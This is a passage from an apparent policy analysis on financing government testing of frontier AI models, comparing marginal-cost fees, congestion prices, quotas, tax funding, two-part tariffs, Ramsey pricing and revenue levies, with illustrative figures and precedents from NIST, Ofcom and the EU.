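Outside benefits here include anything the public gains from the test or the release beyond what the developer earns. If they are zero and the expected harm after testing is $300,000, the fee should be $550,000. A developer that expects to make $800,000 would still release its model, but one that expects to make $400,000 would not. This is the right outcome because releasing the second model would cost society more than it brought in.

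Developers might avoid a compulsory fee by combining several small updates into one large release, launching in another country first, or keeping a model just below the size at which the law applies. They might also use a powerful model inside the company for months without releasing it. The testing body also has less reason to control its costs, since developers must use its service even if it is slow or expensive.

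American testing is voluntary under the June order, although the administration was considering a compulsory review in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. TechTarget questions whether companies that sell to federal agencies or bid for government contracts can refuse in practice. If those companies feel they cannot, a fee would affect them much as if the law required testing. In the European Union, the Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it under Article 92, so a fee could not prevent the evaluation.

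### When there are too few slots

Developers usually want tests in the weeks before a release. A testing body cannot recruit cleared staff or build a secure room that quickly, and a fixed access period prevents it from moving tests to a quieter month. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for the 30-day access period when they plan releases. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had not published the testing framework it finalised in August, so outsiders could not tell how agencies would handle several models submitted at once.

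Suppose the example body receives its usual 40 requests but can complete only 30 tests before the models' release dates. Each of the five large developers values its five tests at $3 million, $2.5 million, $2 million, $1.5 million and $1 million. The 15 small developers want one test each, and the values they place on it range from $300,000 to $1 million in steps of $50,000.

| Method | Slots for large developers | Slots for small developers | Total value to developers |
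|---|---|---|---|
| Price of $775,000 | 25 | 5 | $54.5 million |
| First come, first served, if requests arrive in random order | About 19 | About 11 | About $44.8 million |
| Limit of three tests per developer | 15 | 15 | About $47.3 million |
| Ranking by harm reduced per staff week | Depends on the models | Depends on the models | Depends on the models |

The 30 tests cost the body $7.5 million in each case. The values are what the tests are worth to developers before any fee, and they exclude benefits to the public.

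**A price that clears the queue.** All 40 requests are worth $250,000 to the developers making them, but only 30 are worth $775,000, so charging $775,000 clears the queue. A developer that values a test at $600,000 goes without one. This still follows the marginal-cost rule, because when slots are scarce, the cost of a test includes the value of the test that someone else has to give up. Here, that other test is worth at least $800,000 to its developer. Economists call a price that reflects this a congestion price. It should fall back to $250,000 in quiet months, which gives developers a reason to move tests that can wait.

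To set this price in advance, the body needs to know how many tests developers would buy at each price. It could instead ask for sealed bids and charge every winner the highest losing bid, which is $750,000 here if everyone bids honestly. A large developer might bid too little for its fifth test to lower the price of the other four. It might also delay a rival by buying slots it does not need. The body can limit such purchases by tying each slot to a named model and banning resale.

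The price also shows when expansion is worthwhile. The ten tests left out are worth $5.25 million to the small developers that wanted them. Running them would cost $3.5 million, which includes the marginal cost of each test and the earlier figure of $1 million a year for a secure room that can host ten tests. The body should therefore add the room if it can find the staff. However, it may prefer to keep slots scarce if it keeps the extra revenue from congestion prices.

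The highest bids may come from companies with more cash or more valuable release dates, rather than from those whose tests would most benefit the public. A large developer might outbid a small one for a fifth test, on a minor update, when the small developer has a new model with unusual skill in biology. If the testing body can estimate each test's benefit to the public, it can subtract that amount from the developer's price, but a simple price was supposed to work without that information.

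**First come, first served** is the easiest method to run, because the body needs only a dated list of complete requests. It works reasonably well when waiting hurts all developers about equally. Before release dates, it favors developers that book early, sometimes for models they have not finished training. Large companies with staff to handle the paperwork could take 25 slots at $250,000 each, as many as under the congestion price, for a third of the money. Keeping a deposit when a developer misses its date would discourage speculative bookings, but it would also punish honest delays.

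A quota of three tests per developer gives every small developer a slot and leaves 15 for the large ones. The testing body has to know who owns each company, because a developer could otherwise apply through several subsidiaries. It also has to define a test narrowly enough that a developer can't put three models into one request.

Compared with the congestion price, the quota replaces ten tests for large developers with ten for small ones and reduces the total value to developers by $7.25 million. To offset this loss, each of the small developers' ten tests would have to benefit the public by about $725,000 more than the test it replaces. That could be true if the large developers' fourth and fifth tests are of minor updates, but it is unlikely if they are of new leading models, which tend to have the most dangerous capabilities and the most users.

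**Ranking by expected reduction in harm.** A testing body that exists to protect the public could put the tests that do most for safety first. Staff time is what it lacks, so it should compare the benefit of each test with the number of staff weeks it takes:

priority = chance of finding a serious flaw × chance that the developer fixes it × harm avoided ÷ staff weeks

The first term should count only flaws the developer would have missed on its own. Suppose a full test takes 24 staff weeks and has a 10% chance of finding such a flaw. If it finds one, there is a 60% chance that the flaw gets fixed, which would avoid $80 million of harm. The test's expected benefit is $4.8 million, or $200,000 per staff week. A lighter test of another model takes four staff weeks and has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, with the same 60% chance of a fix, which would avoid $40 million of harm. Its expected benefit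 is smaller, at $1.2 million, but that is $300,000 per staff week. Six such tests would use the same staff time as the full test and reduce expected harm by $7.2 million.

All the inputs are guesses before testing starts, and much of the information comes from the developer. A company that wants a slot can exaggerate its model's abilities, and one that wants to avoid attention can understate them. The AI Security Institute has concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It suggests the amount of computing power used in training as a rough guide, but accepts that this could miss other risky systems. It also suggests testing again when a developer adds tools such as web search or lets customers train the model further. A quick automated test of every candidate would give the body its own evidence for the ranking, but would take some staff time.

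Ranking suits a public safety body best when a few models clearly matter more than the rest. The difference between 29th and 31st place is hard to defend, so the body could rank only the most worrying models and allocate the remaining slots by a congestion price or a quota.

### Rationing without a price: NIST's face recognition tests

NIST has rationed tests of face recognition software for years without using a price. Until 2017 it ran these tests every two to four years, and companies asked for more frequent ones, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). NIST then began accepting software at any time for some tests.

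On most tracks, NIST now lets each developer send one submission every four calendar months, and it can change this limit at any time, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a page last updated in April 2025. NIST handles submissions in the order they arrive. The agreement for one of the ongoing tests, *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), sets no fee. For a separate test on video, NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) describes participation as "free of charge". That test had two submission periods, with a limit of one algorithm per developer in the first and two in the second.

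Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, say the four-month limit is meant to save computing and to slow down developers who would otherwise adjust their software to fit the test data. A price would deal with the computing cost, but a rich company could still pay for repeated attempts until it learned what scores well. An AI testing body that reuses secret questions would have the same problem, so it may need to limit repeat tests even when it has spare slots.

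NIST's other terms make the system harder to abuse. Developers must apply from the email address of an organisation with a real presence on the web, which makes it harder to enter under several names. NIST publishes all results under the organisation's name, and a developer can withdraw without a record only before NIST receives its software, which discourages companies from submitting software just to see how it does. NIST also checks that the software runs correctly and fast enough before starting the full evaluation, so a faulty submission wastes less computing.

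Even so, developers sometimes have to wait. NIST suspended the tests from early August to 8 September 2025 to update its computers and data, as Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions* reports.

A limit of one test every four months would allow each developer about three tests a year. At the example body, that would cut the large developers' requests from 25 to 15 and leave room for all 15 small developers, filling all 30 slots. But requests could still bunch together before release dates, and full AI tests need far more expert time than automated runs of face recognition software. Waiting is also riskier with AI, because a developer in a voluntary scheme may release its new model without a test, while a face recognition company can keep selling its old version until its new one is tested.

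## Deciding how much taxpayers should cover

If the example body charges $250,000 a test, its 40 tests bring in $10 million and leave $40 million of fixed cost unpaid. Taxpayers could cover this deficit, developers could cover it through higher prices, or the two could share it. Economists argued over the same choice for railways, bridges and power stations in the 1930s and 1940s, and most of their arguments apply to AI testing.

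### The dispute between Hotelling and Coase

Hotelling wanted taxes to pay the fixed costs that marginal-cost pricing leaves uncovered. As Frischmann and Hogendorn explain, he thought a price above marginal cost did the same damage as a tax on the service. At the example body, charging $1.25 million for a test with a marginal cost of $250,000 would work like a 400% tax. A tax on the whole population could raise the same $40 million at a very low rate.

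Hotelling also rejected the idea that public projects should pay for themselves. The tolls from a bridge add up to less than its value, because many drivers would have paid more than the toll. He would have used estimates of the traffic and the time saved to decide whether to build a new bridge.

Ronald Coase replied in a 1946 article, reprinted in his *The Firm, the Market, and the Law* (1988). He imagined a central market with one customer on each road leading out of it. A trip down a road costs the same however many goods the carrier takes. If a trip costs $50 and each item costs $10 at the market, one more item adds only $10, so Hotelling's rule would charge customers $10 an item and leave the $50 to taxpayers. A customer who values the goods at only $30 more than their price would still order them, and society would lose $20.

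Coase had three objections to Hotelling's plan. Users who do not pay the fixed cost have no reason to ask whether the service is worth that cost, and the government never finds out whether they would have paid it. The plan also moves income from taxpayers to users. Finally, the taxes themselves do harm, since an income tax discourages work much as a high price discourages buying.

Coase proposed charging $50 for the trip and $10 for each item, an early case for what economists call a two-part tariff. He thought neither average-cost pricing nor tax funding was clearly better if the seller could charge only one price.

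William Vickrey, another economist, defended marginal-cost pricing in 1948. According to Frischmann and Hogendorn, he accepted Coase's answer for costs that a single customer causes, but thought that shared costs mattered more. The Tennessee Valley Authority's dams controlled floods, helped shipping and produced electricity, so any way of splitting their cost among the three was partly arbitrary. Vickrey agreed that governments would struggle to tell which investments were worthwhile, but thought this would be true under any pricing system. Requiring every project to pay for itself would also block some good ones. In 1952, he proposed high fares on New York's most crowded subway trips and low or zero fares against the rush hour. City taxes would cover the shortfall, partly because the subway also helped people who did not ride it.

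Frischmann and Hogendorn conclude that nobody fully settled the dispute. Textbooks still start from marginal cost, but regulators usually make utilities recover their fixed costs from customers, because subsidies are hard to win politically. The US interstate highways come closer to Hotelling's plan. Most have no tolls, and their funding comes mainly from gasoline taxes, which drivers pay as a group.

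### How the objections apply to AI testing

Coase's first objection is strongest when a single developer causes a cost. Suppose a developer wants tests of a model that runs laboratory robots. The testing body would have to spend $2 million writing a suite that nobody else will use, and another $250,000 running it. The developer values the tests at $600,000. If the body charged only the $250,000, the developer would order the work and society would lose $1.65 million. The body should quote the full $2.25 million and expect the developer to decline.

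A chemistry suite that the body uses on every leading model is the kind of shared cost Vickrey had in mind, because the body saves nothing on the suite if one developer leaves. The amount developers would pay also understates the suite's value, because it leaves out the benefit to the public. Suppose the suite costs $10 million, developers would pay a total of $6 million for it, and it prevents $8 million of harm to others. It is worth building because its benefits total $14 million, but developers would not cover its cost. Frischmann and Hogendorn make a similar point about the internet, whose users create benefits for people who pay nothing for the connection. No customer paid for the tests that CAISI ran on DeepSeek's model.

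Still, a body whose fixed costs are covered by taxes needs another way to find out which suites are worth keeping. Coase suspected that the British government would be too generous in a case like this. The body could check whether developers ask for a suite, whether they fix the flaws it finds, and whether government agencies act on the results. Charging the marginal cost also gives the body some information, since a developer that pays $250,000 for a test must value it at least that much.

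The second objection, about income, is stronger for AI testing than it was for railways. Each test sold at marginal cost leaves taxpayers to pay $1 million of fixed cost, so a large developer that buys five tests a year receives a $5 million subsidy. Hotelling expected a government that subsidised many projects to spread the gains widely enough that most people would benefit overall. That is harder to believe when five large companies buy 25 of the 40 tests. Taxpayers get some of the subsidy back as protection from attacks, but only if developers fix the problems testers find.

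The economist Nancy Ruggles, who reviewed the dispute in 1949, found that this objection fails if the taxes fall on the people who use the service and take no more than they gain from it. In that case, no income moves from non-users to users. For AI testing, that would mean raising the money through a compulsory levy on developers instead of from the general public.

### What a dollar of tax costs

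Coase's third objection is about excess burden, the loss to the economy beyond the money a tax raises. Suppose a consultant would take an extra job for as little as $800, and a client offers $1,000. Without a tax, she accepts and gains $200. With a 30% income tax, she would keep $700, so she turns the job down. The $200 gain disappears, and the government collects nothing from the job. The tax she pays on her other work is not part of the excess burden, because the government can spend it.

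The economic loss from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, a result that Frischmann and Hogendorn trace to Jules Dupuit. If a 10% tax causes a loss of $1 million, a 20% tax causes a loss of about $4 million. The second ten points add about $3 million in losses, three times as much as the first ten, but raise no more money than the first ten. A new testing budget comes on top of existing taxes, so the loss from the last dollar raised matters more than the average loss per dollar.

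Hotelling hoped to avoid the problem through taxes that people cannot escape by changing their behaviour, such as a tax on land value. But a testing body has no say in which taxes the government raises. After the economist Abba Lerner pressed him, Hotelling accepted that income taxes discourage work and saving, and called the size of the effect "a question for factual research". Neither Hotelling nor Coase estimated it.

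The burden depends on which tax the government raises and how strongly people respond, so no single figure would fit every budget. The example body's figures assume a burden of 25 cents per dollar of tax, a round number chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A real testing body should use its finance ministry's estimate, if there is one, and check whether a higher or lower estimate would change the decision.

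The government may also be able to fund testing without a new tax. IFP suggests moving money within NIST's main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of it flexible. NIST would then give up whatever else it would have done with that money. If the cancelled research would have produced $1.40 of benefits per dollar, each dollar moved costs society $1.40, compared with $1.25 for each dollar raised by a new tax with a 25-cent burden.

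### The comparison for the example body

Suppose each of the 15 small developers values a test at $600,000, and the five large developers value each of theirs at more than $1.85 million. Charging the average cost then drives out the small developers and pushes the price up to $1.85 million, as before. Each of the 15 lost tests is worth $350,000 more than its marginal cost, so the total loss is $5.25 million.

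If taxpayers pay the $40 million deficit instead, all 40 tests go ahead, but the taxes cause an excess burden of $10 million. On these figures, average-cost pricing does less damage, by $4.75 million. The comparison changes once it includes benefits to the public:

break-even public benefit per lost test = (burden per dollar × fixed cost) ÷ lost tests − private value lost per test

For the example body, this is $10 million ÷ 15 − $350,000, or about $317,000. Tax funding is better only if each lost test would have benefited the public by more than that amount. A test of a small developer's model with unusual skill in biology could meet that condition, but a test of a restaurant-booking chatbot probably wouldn't.

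The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Public benefit per lost test needed for tax funding to win |
|---|---|
| No change | $317,000 |
| Excess burden of 10 cents per dollar | None |
| Excess burden of 50 cents per dollar | $983,000 |
| Fixed cost of $20 million | None |
| Fixed cost of $80 million | $983,000 |
| Small developers value a test at $400,000 | $517,000 |
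| Small developers value a test at $900,000 | $17,000 |
| Each large developer also drops one test, worth $1 million to it | $50,000 |

If testing has no public benefit, tax funding is the better option when the excess burden is below about 13 cents per dollar. The last row shows that average-cost pricing loses most of its advantage if each large developer drops just one test.

Average-cost pricing can also fail completely. In the earlier example of a queue for slots, developers valued their tests at between $300,000 and $3 million. The 40 tests are worth $59.75 million in total, more than the $50 million they cost, but no single price would cover the body's costs. The body would come closest by charging $2 million and selling 15 tests, which would contribute $26.25 million towards its $40 million of fixed costs.

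Coase accepted that this could happen. A government that insisted on a single price high enough to cover all costs would have to close a testing body that developers alone value at more than its cost. Under tax funding, the developers' net gain is $9.75 million and the excess burden is $10 million, so the 40 tests together would need to bring the public only $250,000 of benefit to make up the difference.

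Taxpayers could also cover part of the deficit. Suppose again that small developers value a test at $600,000 and large ones at more than $1.85 million.

| Price per test | Tests sold | Paid from taxes | Excess burden | Private value lost | Total loss before public benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 40 | $40 million | $10 million | None | $10 million |
| $550,000 | 40 | $28 million | $7 million | None | $7 million |
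| $650,000 | 25 | $30 million | $7.5 million | $5.25 million | $12.75 million |
| $1.85 million | 25 | None | None | $5.25 million | $5.25 million |

At a price of $550,000, every developer still buys, and the body needs $12 million less from taxpayers than if it charged marginal cost. Average-cost pricing is then better than the $550,000 price only if the public benefit of each lost test is below about $117,000.

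At $650,000, the small developers leave, and the body needs more tax money than at $550,000. This price causes a larger loss than either charging marginal cost or recovering the full cost. A body that does not know what small developers would pay should therefore keep their price close to marginal cost and seek extra money from customers who are unlikely to leave. *Maximum Output or Maximum Welfare?* (Vickrey, 1971) gives a rule for setting prices in different markets when a budget limit rules out marginal-cost pricing.

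### The case for taxpayers

A test suite is partly a public good because one person's use of it doesn't stop others from using it, and people who never pay can benefit. If the results are public, customers, researchers and rival developers can all learn from them.

Esposito and Zhang expect private companies to underinvest in benchmarks, so they call for steady public or quasi-public funding. They want the questions kept secret, the procedures open, and the governance independent.

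IFP wants CAISI to produce answers the market will not supply, so its proposed budget assigns few staff to testing general abilities, which companies already do well. Taxpayers have a stronger reason to pay for test suites on biological weapons or backdoors in foreign models, because the work may require classified knowledge and there may be no developer who wants to buy the results.

The argument that testing is a public good is weaker when the results stay secret. CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments, which makes it harder to justify charging taxpayers for the whole test suite.

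Taxpayers are also better placed to cover a testing body's costs before it opens. In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposes a larger version of CAISI that would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. The proposal includes a computing centre that could protect model files from hostile governments. The centre would take a long time to build, and the body could not charge for tests there until it was finished.

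### The case for developers

Developers gain from the tests and also cause some of the fixed cost, because their stronger models make the test suites too easy to be useful. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a set of language tests released less than eighteen months before models beat its human benchmark. No single test of a model caused this, so a fee per test could not recover the replacement cost precisely. But the companies building the most advanced models caused much of that cost as a group, and the public could reasonably ask them to pay for new suites.

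Another common argument is that whoever creates a risk should pay to control it. Coase's essay *The Problem of Social Cost*, in the same 1988 book, complicates this with the case of a confectioner whose machines disturbed the doctor next door. Letting the machines run harmed the doctor, but stopping them would have harmed the confectioner. Coase thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm, and that blaming one side did not show how to do that.

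For AI, his reasoning often implies that the developer should pay. If a model helps criminals hack hospitals, thousands of hospitals could each pay for better defences, or the developer could repair the model's safeguards once. The repair will usually be cheaper if the model runs on the developer's own machines. Once an open-weight model is public, the developer can no longer repair every copy, so others have to do more of the defending. Even where the developer should pay, the fee for a voluntary test shouldn't include a charge for risk.

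Large developers can also afford to pay. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue would spend just under 2% of it on five tests at $1.85 million each, while a company with $3 million would spend more than 60% on one test. If large developers would keep buying at $1.85 million, cutting their price to $250,000 would cost taxpayers $40 million and save those five companies the same amount. The excess burden of the taxes would be a pure loss, which only the 15 extra tests could justify.

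### Stable income and control of costs

A testing body has to pay its core staff every year, and neither taxes nor fees guarantee the money. Congress can cut a budget or leave it unchanged while the work grows, as it did with CAISI's $10 million. Borrowing from a temporary fund, as CAISI did, only postpones the problem. FAS recommends a budget line approved for several years at a time, an initial authorisation of five years, and an independent review after three.

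Relying on fees is risky when a few customers pay most of them, because fee income can fall faster than a government budget. If one of the example body's five large developers left when the price was $1.85 million per test, the body would lose $9.25 million in fees and save only $1.25 million in costs. To cover the remaining $8 million, it would have to raise the price for the other four to $2.25 million per test, which might lead them to buy fewer tests.

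Fees may keep costs down better than tax funding does. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that user charges make it easier for politicians to judge the managers of a public service, and for citizens to judge the politicians. Developers that pay for tests have a reason to complain about waste, and if testing is voluntary they can stop buying. But this pressure is weak when the testing body can pass all its extra costs on to companies that can't get tested elsewhere. A tax-funded body has to defend its spending to the legislature, which may know little about what an AI test should cost.

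Charging developers the marginal cost of each test and funding the fixed costs separately would keep some pressure on spending from both developers and legislators. Developers would question a bill for $400,000 if the last test cost $250,000, and legislators would review the budget for test suites, staff and secure rooms. General taxes are the natural source of funding for setting up the body and for tests that no developer orders. For suites that mainly serve the most advanced models, there is a good case for raising much of the money from large developers as a group, through a charge that does not rise with the number of tests they request.

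## Charging developers for the fixed costs

The example body could cover its $40 million deficit by charging developers a yearly membership fee, a higher price per test or a compulsory levy. All three could raise the same amount in principle, but they differ in how they affect the number of tests developers buy and how much the body loses if a large customer leaves.

### Two-part tariffs

A two-part tariff combines a regular fee for belonging to a scheme with a separate price for each use, as in Coase's proposal for deliveries from a market. For AI testing, a developer's yearly bill would be:

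bill = membership fee + (price per test × number of tests)

Suppose the example body charges each of the five large developers $8 million a year for membership and charges small developers no membership fee. Everyone pays $250,000 per test. Membership brings in $40 million and the 40 tests bring in $10 million, which covers the full $50 million. A large developer pays $9.25 million for its five tests, and a small one pays $250,000 for its single test.

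A large developer would pay the same $9.25 million if it bought five tests at $1.85 million each, the average-cost price after small developers drop out. The two-part tariff keeps the small developers in and lowers the price of an extra test to $250,000 for members. A company that values its fifth test at $1 million would buy it at that price but not at $1.85 million.

The tariff can work even where no single price would. In the earlier queue example, each large developer values its five tests at between $1 million and $3 million apiece, or $10 million in total. Its bill is $9.25 million, so it gains $750,000 by buying membership. The small developers all value their tests at more than $250,000, so they buy too.

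However, the scheme could collapse if one large developer left. The other four would then have to pay $10 million each for membership. Their tests are worth only $8.75 million more to each of them than the per-test charges, so they would leave too. Multi-year commitments would reduce this risk. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta set up an irrevocable trust that initially received $130 million to cover six years. This protects the board for a while, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

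The body also has to decide who pays for membership. Charging all 20 developers $2 million each would drive out a small developer that values its only test at $600,000. Letting developers choose between joining and paying per test would not work either, because a large developer could save $8 million by paying per test.

Limiting non-members to one test a year would help, but not enough to make large developers join. In the queue example, a large developer would gain $2.75 million from buying only its most valuable test, compared with $750,000 from joining. To make joining as attractive, the body would have to cut the membership fee to $6 million, leaving it $10 million short. It therefore needs to assign developers to the two groups itself, using something it can check, such as yearly revenue.

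### Ramsey pricing

If the body can charge only per test, it can still charge some customers more than others. Ramsey pricing, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, sets the highest mark-ups for customers whose demand falls least when the price rises. Economists measure this response by elasticity. If demand has an elasticity of 0.2, a 1% rise in price reduces the number of tests bought by about 0.2%. The rule is:

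(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = k ÷ elasticity

The number k is the same for every group, and the body raises it until the mark-ups cover the fixed cost. Any mark-up deters some worthwhile tests, and the rule sets prices so that raising a little more money from either group would do about the same harm.

Suppose large developers have an elasticity of 0.2 and small ones 1.5, and that they buy 25 and 15 tests at the resulting prices. A k of about 0.173 then covers the $40 million:

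| | Large developers | Small developers |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Mark-up as a share of the price | 86% | 12% |
| Price per test | $1.83 million | $283,000 |
| Tests bought | 25 | 15 |
| Contribution to fixed costs | $39.5 million | $0.5 million |

These figures assume stronger demand than the earlier examples. If the elasticities were the same at every price, large developers would want about 37 tests at $250,000 each, and small ones about 18. The mark-ups would therefore reduce demand by roughly 15 tests.

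A public testing body would struggle to estimate the elasticities. If it has never charged for tests, it has no record of how developers respond to prices. Five large customers are also too few for a reliable statistical estimate. Asking developers would not help much, because each would have a reason to say a high price would drive it away.

A wrong estimate of elasticity could be expensive. Suppose the large developers would still want 37 tests at $250,000 each, but their elasticity is really 0.4. At $1.83 million per test, they would buy only about 17, and the body would be about $13 million short.

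The prices would also be hard to defend in public. Large developers would pay more than six times as much as small ones for the same work. Many people would accept that difference if it were based on ability to pay, but the rule charges the most to customers with the fewest alternatives. If a small company needed a government test to win a hospital contract, while a large one was willing to use a private evaluator, the rule would charge the small company more.

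In this example, the calculation makes little difference. Small developers contribute only about $500,000 towards the fixed cost, so the body could raise the same money by charging them $250,000 per test and large developers $1.85 million. But either set of prices discourages extra tests. With the values in the queue example, each large developer would buy only three tests at $1.83 million each, leaving about $16 million of the fixed cost unpaid.

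### A levy on revenue

A revenue levy is a compulsory charge that divides the fixed cost between companies in proportion to their sales:

developer's levy = fixed cost × developer's revenue ÷ combined revenue of all payers

If the five large developers have a combined revenue of $200 billion, the example body needs 0.02% of it to raise $40 million. With one possible set of revenues, their bills compare as follows with equal shares of $8 million:

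| Yearly revenue | Levy at 0.02% | Equal share as a percentage of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $20 million | 0.008% |
| $60 billion | $12 million | 0.013% |
| $30 billion | $6 million | 0.027% |
| $9.5 billion | $1.9 million | 0.084% |
| $500 million | $100,000 | 1.6% |

An equal share costs the smallest company 1.6% of its revenue, 200 times the rate for the largest. The levy costs every company 0.02% of its revenue.

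The levy has almost no effect on a developer's decisions about testing or sales. A developer still pays $250,000 for each additional test, and each additional $1 million of revenue adds only $200 to its levy. It also cannot avoid the levy by refusing tests. If the largest company closed, the rate for the others would double to 0.04%, but they could not leave the scheme.

A minimum revenue threshold would exempt small companies from the levy. If the threshold were $500 million, a developer that reached it would suddenly owe $100,000, much less than the $8 million it would owe under equal shares. The body could remove this jump by charging only for revenue above $500 million. The rate would rise slightly, to 0.0203%, and a company with revenue of $510 million would pay about $2,000.

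The largest company could reasonably complain that it would pay half the fixed cost even if it caused no more work than the others. But it would also have the most customers who might lose confidence in AI after a serious accident, and $20 million would be a very small part of its revenue.

### Revenue, computing, users or releases

A levy can use a different measure of size, known as its base. Each base gives a developer some way to reduce its bill.

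| Base | What it roughly measures | How a developer could pay less |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Ability to pay | Record AI income under another product or company |
| Computing used in training | How capable the model is | Train a smaller model on a larger one's answers |
| Users | How many people a flaw could affect | Reach people through other companies' products |
| Number of releases | How much testing is needed | Combine updates or keep models for internal use |

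A levy based on revenue can use the accounts companies already keep, but someone has to decide which revenue counts. Suppose a company earns most of its money from advertising and also develops AI models. If the levy covers all revenue, the company could pay more than a specialist AI company with a more dangerous model. If it covers only AI revenue, the company has to estimate how much of its advertising income depends on AI. Revenue can also be unclear when a developer sells through a cloud provider. If a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $20, the developer might record revenue of either $100 or $80.

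Computing use is more closely tied to the cost of replacing test suites that models have outgrown. A fee based on it could also cover a powerful model that a company uses internally and never sells. But computing use is only loosely linked to danger. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for compulsory government approval of advanced models, uses a computing threshold to decide which models need approval. It warns that the threshold may fail to separate safe models from dangerous ones, and calls for more research on tracking computing use.

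A charge per unit of computing would also need frequent changes. *Certified Safe* estimates that the computing used in training had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017. If that continued, a charge that raised $40 million one year would raise more than $160 million the next. Dividing a fixed total among developers in proportion to their computing would avoid this, although a developer that found a more efficient way to train could still build a stronger model and pay less.

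Charging by the number of users makes sense for a chatbot that people use directly, but less sense for a model that businesses build into other products. If large developers had 2 billion monthly users between them, each developer would owe two cents per user per year. The developer of a free chatbot with 100 million users would owe $2 million a year, even if it made a loss. A company that sold its model to 1,000 banks would owe $20 if each bank counted as one user, although a flaw in the model could affect millions of bank customers. The developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people use it.

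Charging per release would bring back the main problem with average-cost pricing. With 40 releases a year, developers would pay $1 million for each one on top of the cost of its test, which would give them a reason to delay safety fixes until the next large update. Kalkar and colleagues propose a more flexible charge, with bands for the expected amount of work that depend on the model family, how much the model has changed, the access evaluators need and the complexity of the assessment. A small update could then cost less than a new model, but the testing body would have to decide which updates are small.

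### Ofcom's online safety fees

Britain already uses a revenue levy to pay for online safety regulation. The communications regulator, Ofcom, sent the first invoices in October 2026. According to Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025), the rate is the total cost Ofcom has to recover divided by the combined qualifying worldwide revenue of the companies that have to pay. Each company pays that percentage of its own qualifying revenue.

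Companies pay Online Safety Act fees only if their qualifying revenue is at least £250 million and their relevant UK revenue is at least £10 million. Taylor Wessing's *UK Online Safety Act fees regime kicks off* (2026) reports that Ofcom had indicated a rate of 0.02–0.03% before the first invoices, close to the example body's 0.02%. At Ofcom's indicated rates, a company with £250 million in qualifying revenue would pay £50,000–75,000.

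The calculation is simple once Ofcom knows each company's revenue, but that figure is harder to get. Only revenue connected with the regulated parts of a service counts, so companies often have to divide up their income. Revenue from an unregulated product can count too, if the company would not have earned it without the regulated service. According to Ofcom, more than 40 companies sent in returns for the first year. Some gave too little evidence, and Ofcom used its legal powers to demand more.

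Ofcom cannot set an exact rate until it has checked the returns. The first invoices therefore went out about halfway through the 2026/27 charging year and were based on 2024 revenue. From 2027, Ofcom expects to publish the rate in March and send invoices from April. An AI levy with a similar delay would undercharge fast-growing developers and overcharge those whose sales had fallen.

If Ofcom collects too much or too little, it adjusts the next year's fees. If the example body collected $42 million for a $40 million cost, the same rule would reduce the next year's levy by $2 million. *Duties of providers of regulated services*, the part of the Online Safety Act on fees, also requires Ofcom to publish its costs each year, along with the fees it has received and those still outstanding.

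Meta has gone to court over Ofcom's use of worldwide revenue to set fees. Anews' *Meta challenges UK media regulator over fees, fines* (2026) reports Meta's argument that this method makes "a handful of companies" pay most of the cost of regulating a wide range of services. Meta thinks the charges should be based on the services regulated in a particular country, according to UA.News' *Meta challenges Ofcom's UK fees and fines methodology*. Ofcom says its approach is proportionate. The High Court began hearing the case on 13 October 2026 and had not ruled by the end of the month, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026).

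Switching to UK revenue would change each company's share without reducing the total, because Ofcom would still have to recover its costs. Suppose a quarter of the example developers' $200 billion revenue came from the testing body's own country. The levy would have to be 0.08% of domestic revenue to raise $40 million. This would shift some of the cost from companies that earn most of their revenue abroad to those that earn most of it domestically.

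Developers would find it harder to avoid a levy on worldwide revenue by moving revenue abroad than a levy on domestic revenue, but several governments could charge for the same sales. If ten countries each charged 0.02% of worldwide revenue, a developer operating in all of them would pay 0.2%.

It may also be difficult to collect the money from foreign companies. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) says Ofcom can struggle to recover fines from overseas sites with no UK assets. An AI testing body would face the same problem if a foreign developer ignored its invoice. Any money it failed to collect would have to come from taxpayers or the other developers.

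### The European Union's charge for users

The European Commission charges very large online platforms and search engines for supervising them under the Digital Services Act. It divides the cost mainly according to each service's average monthly users in the EU. The Act caps a company's total fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many people use its service. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports that Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024.

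Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees, and the EU's General Court ruled in September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release on the ruling, the Commission had counted users with a common method that relied on data from outside companies, and had set out that method in the decisions that set each company's fee. The court held that a method so essential to the fee belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the Commission makes under powers the law grants it.

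The court annulled the fee decisions but kept them in effect for up to 12 months after its judgments became final, so that the Commission could correct the mistake. It found nothing wrong with the companies' duty to pay. It also accepted that the Commission could use a common method, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

The court did not decide whether using outside data was fair, according to *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* (Tar and Newman, 2025). Meta and TikTok had also complained that profitable firms paid too much while loss-making platforms with many users paid no fee, according to *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (Catenaa, 2025).

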